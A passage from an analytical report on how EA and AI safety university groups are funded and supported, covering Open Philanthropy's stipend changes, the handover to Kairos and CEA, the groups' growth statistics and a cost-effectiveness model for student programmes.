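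The second change affected both kinds of group. Open Philanthropy would no longer pay undergraduates for part-time organising, though it would still cover AI safety groups' expenses and fund people working full-time on student programmes. The first version of the announcement also ended stipends for graduate students. Rose corrected this on 21 January 2025, explaining that paying graduate students was less unusual and that their time was worth more on average. The correction applied only to groups outside EA, so a graduate student could still apply to Open Philanthropy for pay to run an AI safety group, but not an EA group.

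CEA (2024) did not replace the stipends. It had taken over paying two full-time EA organisers that summer, but said it lacked the capacity to start paying part-time ones and would study the question. Its university team then had the equivalent of fewer than three full-time staff. CEA's grants for expenses were also less flexible than Open Philanthropy's, because CEA sets guideline amounts for particular items.

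### The dispute over stipends

Before the change, Open Philanthropy typically paid undergraduates in the United States $21 to $27 an hour, and other part-time organisers $25 to $32. An undergraduate working ten hours a week for a 15-week semester would have earned roughly $3,200 to $4,100. CEA had paid organisers of new EA groups less, at $1,500 a semester for five to seven hours a week. It suspended those guaranteed stipends in late 2023 because it thought the money could be better spent elsewhere.

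Rose called the decision difficult. In Open Philanthropy's surveys, organisers reported that stipends made them more motivated and effective and increased their hours, and a few said they could not have organised without the money. But they also reported that other students often took a mildly or moderately negative view of the payments, and some organisers were reluctant to mention them. Rose wanted groups to spend their "weirdness points" wisely. Organisers already have to explain unusual ideas, and Rose did not want them to have to defend their pay as well.

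In 2022 Zabel had taken nearly the opposite position. She knew the payments might look frivolous, but she would generally rather explain an unconventional choice than give up a good one for fear of disapproval. She was fairly confident that raising pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worthwhile if it made a group 5 percentage points more likely to be very strong rather than average. Rose's announcement included no figures that could be used to test this.

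Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure and often criticises Open Philanthropy, argued that the funder was wasting money in order to look frugal. EA groups teach students to judge spending by its results. He said their organisers would now have to explain that the stipends were worth the money but that their funder had dropped them because people found them odd. He expected the groups to lose more respect over this in the long run than they had over the stipends.

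One commenter replied that a funder can count harm to a group's reputation as a downside of a grant, so Open Philanthropy had not abandoned any principle. Another doubted that stipends had been good value. Almost every other student society relies on volunteers, and a group that recruits people to altruism may be less persuasive if it pays its recruiters.

To settle the dispute over stipends, Open Philanthropy would need to know how much more a group achieves for each dollar spent on them. Its surveys of organisers are a poor guide, because the organisers were judging their own work and had an interest in keeping their pay. Even an exact count of the extra hours organisers worked would not include the effect of any students staying away because they disliked the stipends.

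Other critics worried about students who need to earn money. One organiser, who ran an EA group alone, wrote that a part-time grant had been the most important thing in setting it up, and feared that only well-off students would be able to lead groups. Another commenter suspected that few applicants had depended on the money. A third cited surveys in which 56% of full-time undergraduates in Britain and 43% of full-time students in the United States had paid jobs. Those figures don't measure how many organisers would give up their groups without a stipend.

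One proposed compromise was for Open Philanthropy to keep stipends for students in financial need and cap them at ordinary campus wages. This would have addressed the worry about poorer students at a lower cost, and pay close to that of a library job might have attracted less comment. Rose did not discuss this option in the announcement.

### Kairos takes over the money

In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its university programme and handed the funding of most AI safety groups to Kairos. It said that no organisation had previously been a clear candidate for this work, and that organisers had benefited from more active support than it could offer. AI safety groups could now get money and mentoring from the same organisation, as EA groups had been able to since January.

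Kairos's announcement, *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025), sets out the new terms. Pathfinder replaced both Open Philanthropy's programme and Kairos's own mentoring scheme. Each group first gets $500, then longer-term funding based on a budget that the organisers draft with their mentor. Some graduate students may also receive a stipend. Groups without their own legal entity spend the money with a capped card from BERI, a charity that handles the administration, so organisers no longer receive grants in their personal bank accounts. Covarrubias and Topaz promised that the funding amounts and the standard for admission would stay about the same.

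Applicants must help run an AI safety group or plan to found one, and must know enough to explain the main risks to a beginner. Topaz later specified that groups focused on AI policy, security or the welfare of AI systems also qualify, anywhere in the world. Mentors normally need at least a year's experience running a group. Organisers who have already done the programme can apply to Pathfinder for funding alone and get a decision within a month.

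Open Philanthropy had also recommended $886,285 to Kairos for mentoring, workshops and residencies for AI safety groups, according to Good Ventures. Kairos (2026) announced a grant of $50 million over two years from the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving. That is more than eight times what the University Organizer Fellowship had recommended by April 2024.

The two sums are not comparable, because the new grant covers all of Kairos's work. Besides Pathfinder, this includes SPAR, career workshops, a residency for non-researchers, a database of job candidates and an incubator for new organisations. Kairos did not say how much of the money would go to student groups.

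Kairos plans to spend more on student groups. A new groups team will try to start groups at leading universities, and Kairos wants to fund regional organisers who each look after several groups. The head of the team will earn $140,000 to $195,000 a year, or up to $270,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area. Pathfinder still doesn't pay undergraduates, so much of the new spending is likely to go to the professionals who support them.

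Kairos grew from three staff in January 2026 to 12 by the time of the announcement. It said it had become more enthusiastic about student groups because its most promising participants were starting useful work sooner than it expected. One commenter worried that Kairos was expanding in too many new directions at once and would find it hard to tell which were succeeding.

### What CEA offers EA groups in 2026

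CEA's Organizer Support Program now takes organisers of city and national groups as well as students. The autumn 2026 round offers at least three meetings with a mentor, optional workshops and help with planning. New organisers also get a sample plan for their first semester and training in how to run a discussion. CEA prefers applicants who have spent at least 20 hours on EA ideas and whose groups will run an introductory fellowship that semester. It refers organisers of AI safety groups to Pathfinder. The program pays no stipend, but CEA asks applicants to get in touch if that would affect whether they can take part.

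Groups apply separately for money. CEA's *Group Support Grants* lists default amounts of $400 to $1,500 a year for small groups, $1,500 to $4,500 for medium ones and $4,500 to $9,000 for large ones, adjusted for the local cost of living. One organiser must first pass an interview about EA and running groups, which about three-quarters of active lead organisers have done. The grants cover books, food, advertising, rooms and sometimes a retreat, but not co-working space or anyone's time. CEA paused payments in June and July 2025, half a year after it took over from Open Philanthropy, and CEA's *Apply now* (2025) announced that they would resume on 11 August.

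In early 2025, AI safety groups commonly asked Open Philanthropy for $2,000 to $10,000 a year, and Kairos said it would fund them at similar levels. A typical AI safety group may therefore have somewhat more to spend than a typical EA group.

An EA group can still use CEA's money for an AI safety fellowship, but a separate AI safety group cannot apply for it. Students who want to run such a fellowship can get support from CEA if they call their group an EA group, or from Kairos if they call it an AI safety group.

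### Decisions and motives

The announcements are strong evidence of who decided what and when, because they came from the people who controlled the money, but they are weaker evidence of motive. CEA in 2022 and Open Philanthropy in 2024 and 2025 each assured organisers that the change did not reflect a lower opinion of student groups. This may have been true every time, but the funders were writing to people whose work they wanted to continue, and would have had reason to say the same if they had become less enthusiastic.

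In the division of December 2024, Open Philanthropy kept the AI safety groups and gave up the EA groups. Seven months later it gave up most of the AI safety groups too, once it thought another organisation could take them. This fits Rose's explanation that it wanted to hand small grants to specialists, and suggests that it had not divided the groups because it judged AI safety groups to be better.

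The $50 million grant shows that Coefficient Giving gives high priority to bringing people into AI safety. Showing that it also rates AI safety groups above EA groups would require knowing how much of its money reaches each kind and what it thinks each achieves. Rose mentioned evaluations that found student groups had often helped graduates into jobs that do a lot of good, but did not publish separate results for the two kinds of group.

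## Counts and surveys: how many students the groups reach and where they go

CEA and Kairos have each published figures on the people they support. CEA counts how many students come to EA groups and tracks how involved they become. Kairos counts the organisers of AI safety groups and tracks the jobs that people in its programmes later take. Both published their results for 2025 and 2026 alongside appeals for new staff, so they had reasons to present those results favourably.

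### Growth in CEA's EA groups

CEA's pilot programme, which began in July 2024, gives close attention to EA groups at ten leading universities: Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford and Cambridge. CEA also offers lighter support to university groups around the world through a wider programme.

| Programme | People counted | 2024 | 2025 | Actual rise | Rise CEA published |
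|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Came to an introductory event | 205 | 638 | 211% | 211% |
| Pilot | Finished an introductory fellowship | 113 | 235 | 108% | 209% |
| Pilot | Highly engaged members | 36 | 84 | 133% | 233% |
| Wider | Came to an introductory event | about 1,000 | about 1,500 | 50% | 50% |
| Wider | Finished an introductory fellowship | about 650 | about 700 | 8% | 9% |
| Wider | Highly engaged members | about 200 | about 275 | 38% | 135% |

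Three of the published percentages are about 100 points too high. CEA seems to have given each 2025 figure as a percentage of the 2024 figure instead of the percentage increase.

The pilot groups still grew quickly, but some of that growth was recovery from a low starting point. CEA (2026) reported that engagement with most of its programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, and that it revived several pilot groups during 2025. Many of the extra people also attended only an event. The wider programme's introductory events drew about 500 more people than in 2024, but only about 50 more finished a fellowship.

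In autumn 2024 CEA set targets for each pilot group to produce at least eight new highly engaged people and 50 fellowship graduates annually by the 2026–27 academic year. The 2025 totals, divided among ten groups, come to 8.4 highly engaged members and 23.5 graduates per group.

CEA's target is stricter than the count behind the 8.4 average, so the average doesn't show that CEA met the target early. The target covers new people who are already taking significant actions because of EA's principles, and in one place *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program* gives it as eight per graduating class. The 2025 count apparently includes members who were also highly engaged the year before, and CEA classes highly engaged members as only starting to take substantial action. If members stay highly engaged for two years on average, a steady total of 84 would mean about four new people per group each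 year. Some groups may also be well below the average. The definitions match much better for fellowship graduates, where the groups were less than halfway to the target.

The pilot takes a lot of staff time. The head of CEA's university team estimated that from May to autumn 2024 the team spent about 20% of its time on the pilot groups and at least 30% on broad support. The wider programme had more than five times as many highly engaged members that year. CEA accepts the pilot's lower numbers because it thinks these universities have an unusual concentration of talented students.

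### Kairos's organisers and their careers

Kairos (2026) reported that Pathfinder had grown from 15 organisers a semester to over 100. Some of this growth probably came from the transfer of funding from Open Philanthropy in July 2025. Interest in AI safety was also rising for reasons unrelated to student groups. Applications to SPAR, Kairos's online research programme, rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and many applicants said recent events such as the release of Claude Mythos had prompted them to apply.

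Kairos also looked for people who had taken part in any of its programmes and now worked full-time on AI safety. An AI agent searched for former participants, and staff then checked each case by hand and found about 80 people working at organisations they considered committed to the cause. Kairos called this a conservative estimate, which is reasonable because the search would have missed anyone it could not trace. Working out a success rate would also require the total number of participants, which must be large, since SPAR alone expected to accept well over 500 people in its latest round.

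The 80 are a poor guide to what happens to ordinary members of AI safety groups. Pathfinder's participants are organisers, so a student who only attended a group's meetings would not be counted, even if the group led directly to a job. Kairos believes that a large fraction of the 80 owe their new careers mainly to its programmes. It bases this partly on surveys it ran before and after, and partly on the fact that many of them had used no other AI safety programme. This evidence makes the claim more plausible, but people who apply to such programmes already want to work on AI safety, and some would have found another way into the field.

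Kairos estimates that its most promising participants now start doing useful work within about 5 to 9 months, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. The new estimate covers only those Kairos judged to be roughly the top 10% of participants in SPAR and the top 30% in Pathfinder, not the typical student. Staff may also be quicker to notice promise in people who are already moving fast. Among recent participants, only the fast ones can have started work so far, so the average will rise as slower ones start.

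Kairos attributes most of the change to a stronger sense of urgency. More people are taking risks, such as dropping out of university to work on AI safety or leaving well-paid jobs to retrain. A shorter wait may therefore mean that students are giving up more to enter the field rather than that the programmes are preparing them better.

### How many universities have an AI safety group

*Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, July 2026) reported that 37 of the top 100 US universities had an AI safety group, based on data the two had compiled by hand. Both had founded groups themselves and were launching the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a Kairos-funded project to find founders at universities without a group. The gap in coverage was their main argument for the project.

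The count soon went out of date. The University of Pennsylvania was on the list of priority institutions without a group, but in August Hazem (2026), in *Help re-start AI safety at UPenn*, was already recruiting students, with the initiative's encouragement, to revive a group there that had evidently lapsed.

Pennsylvania was also the only one of CEA's eight American pilot universities on the list. The other seven presumably had AI safety groups, yet the pilot EA groups as a whole grew in 2025. This is some evidence that AI safety groups don't inevitably displace EA groups, although few EA groups get as much help from CEA as these did.

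Earlier counts suggest that AI safety groups spread quickly. In 2022, *AI safety university groups* put the number of groups running substantial AI safety programmes at 16, rising to about 30 by November, when there were more than 80 EA groups at universities. Organisers counted about 70 AI safety groups in 2024. These numbers can't be compared directly, because the early ones cover the whole world and include EA groups that ran a course on AI safety, while Chin and Rodskog looked only at leading American universities.

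### The 2023 survey of career influences

Chin and Rodskog supported their case with a 2023 Open Philanthropy survey in which university groups were the most common influence on the careers of people working on catastrophic risks. Asya Bergal gives the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), an article written to persuade more people to take up capacity-building work. Bergal works on the team at Coefficient Giving that funds student groups.

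The survey covered 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included employees of AI companies, staff of research, policy and field-building organisations, and promising people early in their careers. Respondents listed, without prompting, the four most important influences on their current career path. University groups were the most common answer, given by 82 people (25%), compared with 66 (20%) for 80,000 Hours and 38 (12%) for EA conferences.

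The ranking depends partly on how Open Philanthropy sorted the answers, because it put all university groups in one category but gave each author a separate one. The writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, William MacAskill, Peter Singer, Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Scott Alexander received 101 mentions in total. Some people may have named more than one of them, so it is unclear whether a single category for writing would have ranked above university groups.

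Bergal acknowledged other weaknesses in the survey. Open Philanthropy found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that recruit people into the field, and respondents who knew who was asking may have thought first of programmes it funded. Everyone surveyed was also already in the field or likely to enter it, so the survey measured how often successful recruits credit a student group, not how often a student group produces a recruit.

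The published results do not separate EA groups from AI safety groups. EA groups probably deserve most of the credit, because the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022 and Harvard's AI safety group began only in spring 2022. Bergal also thought that, before 2023, many more people came to AI safety through EA. Chin and Rodskog therefore used evidence mostly about EA groups to argue for more AI safety groups. AI safety groups may well have the same effect, but the survey was too early to test this.

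### What organisers think about ties to EA

The 2024 guide based on the experience of 13 AI safety groups included a poll from a workshop for about 15 organisers, who voted for or against 21 statements, with some casting half votes. Most opposed joint social events with EA groups. This reluctance was specific to EA, since they favoured working with a university's AI ethics club by 8 votes to 0.5 and unanimously supported working with its general AI club. However, seven wanted to discuss joint events, and the guide marked the broader claim that AI safety groups should actively distance themselves from EA as uncertain.

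They agreed, by 9 to 0.5, that advertising should mention catastrophic risks, a subject that the two movements share and that Harvard's founders had played down in 2022. But they voted 8 to 3.5 against being as frank as possible if that meant sounding full of doom.

The poll shows what some experienced organisers preferred, but its sample is far too small to describe all 70 or so groups. No one checked whether groups that distanced themselves from EA did better. The organisers also voted 9 to 2 for accepting fewer than half of applicants to introductory fellowships, so a small number of fellowship graduates can be deliberate.

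### An early model of cost-effectiveness

In July 2023, analysts working for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, tried to calculate how much research a student group produces for the money spent on it. Their model, described in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by an average machine learning research scientist at peak productivity. The work must be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, which tries to make AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. Compared with a scientist's year, a doctoral student's or an engineer's counts for a tenth as much and a professor's for ten times as much.

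For each participant, the model adds up research over 60 years:

QARYs = type of researcher × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (time spent on research × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

The benefit of a programme is the difference between this total with the programme and without it. In the analysts' simplest example, $200,000 supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Because of the programme, those who become scientists spend 58 years researching adversarial robustness instead of topics irrelevant to safety. Each student adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the ten add 11.6, or 58 per million dollars.

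The analysts estimated that a hypothetical AI safety group like those at Harvard, MIT and Stanford would cost $350,000 and produce 50 QARYs, or about 140 per million dollars. Their estimates per million dollars were 340 for undergraduate research stipends, 170 for paying an exceptionally able scientist to switch to safety research for a year, and 19 for the Center's own summer course.

These results depend heavily on guesses. The analysts put the group's benefit at 980 QARYs before allowing for productivity, people leaving the field and the lower value of later research. They assumed that research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, so work done in ten years is worth about a tenth as much as work done today. The AI safety group came first among the four student programmes they compared when the discount rate was very high, because it included doctoral students who would soon be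 doing research, but joint last when the rate was very low. Reasonable disagreement about which research topics matter could change the results by a factor of 1,000.

The analysts said most of their inputs were second-hand guesses made after "a short moment of thought" and then adjusted. One commenter asked which inputs were the Center's own opinions and which came from evidence such as feedback surveys.

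The modelled group is also unusually well funded. Most AI safety groups ask for $2,000 to $10,000 a year, which is at most about 3% of the modelled budget. Harvard's group had more than the model assumes, since Good Ventures lists a single grant of $550,000 for it. If that grant produced the same 50 QARYs, the result would fall to about 91 QARYs per million dollars.

The analysts did not model an EA group. Such a group would have scored low, because their unit counts only technical AI safety research, and a member who went into AI policy, pandemic preparedness or global health would add nothing.

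### Why the numbers do not rank the two kinds of group

CEA's 84 highly engaged members at pilot groups are not equivalent to Kairos's 80 people in AI safety jobs, because a highly engaged student may be years from a job and may choose any cause. CEA also estimated that about 2,700 people who had recently used its programmes were in clearly high-impact jobs in 2025, up from about 2,250 in 2024. But that estimate includes people who came through conferences or online programmes, and CEA had to extrapolate the end of the year after a problem with its data supplier.

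Neither organisation compared its participants with similar students who had no group to join. Harvard's AI safety group could make such a comparison, because it rejects about half of the applicants to its introductory course. If it tracked the applicants it narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected, any later difference in their careers would be much better evidence of the course's effect than a count of successes. MIT's fivefold gap in applications measures only interest, so it can't replace this comparison.

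Several organisations can also count the same person as a success. Adam Kaufman, who now works at Redwood Research, told Bergal that Harvard's AI safety group was probably fairly important to his career choice. He also credited a conversation at a retreat run by the Harvard and MIT groups, and an internship at Redwood through MATS. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, ranked his university's EA group first among his influences, ahead of a book, a workshop and several AI safety programmes. He would count as a success for both an EA group and AI safety field-building. Organisers can also appear in both sets of records, because CEA mentored AI safety organisers before Kairos took over.

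The costs are just as hard to separate. CEA spent $21.8 million on its operations in 2025, but that covers conferences, websites and an office in Oxford as well as student groups. Kairos's $50 million grant pays for much more than Pathfinder. Some grants pay for both kinds of group. Open Philanthropy's *Arcadia Impact* lists a November 2023 grant of $405,254 for EA and AI safety groups in London, without dividing the sum between them.
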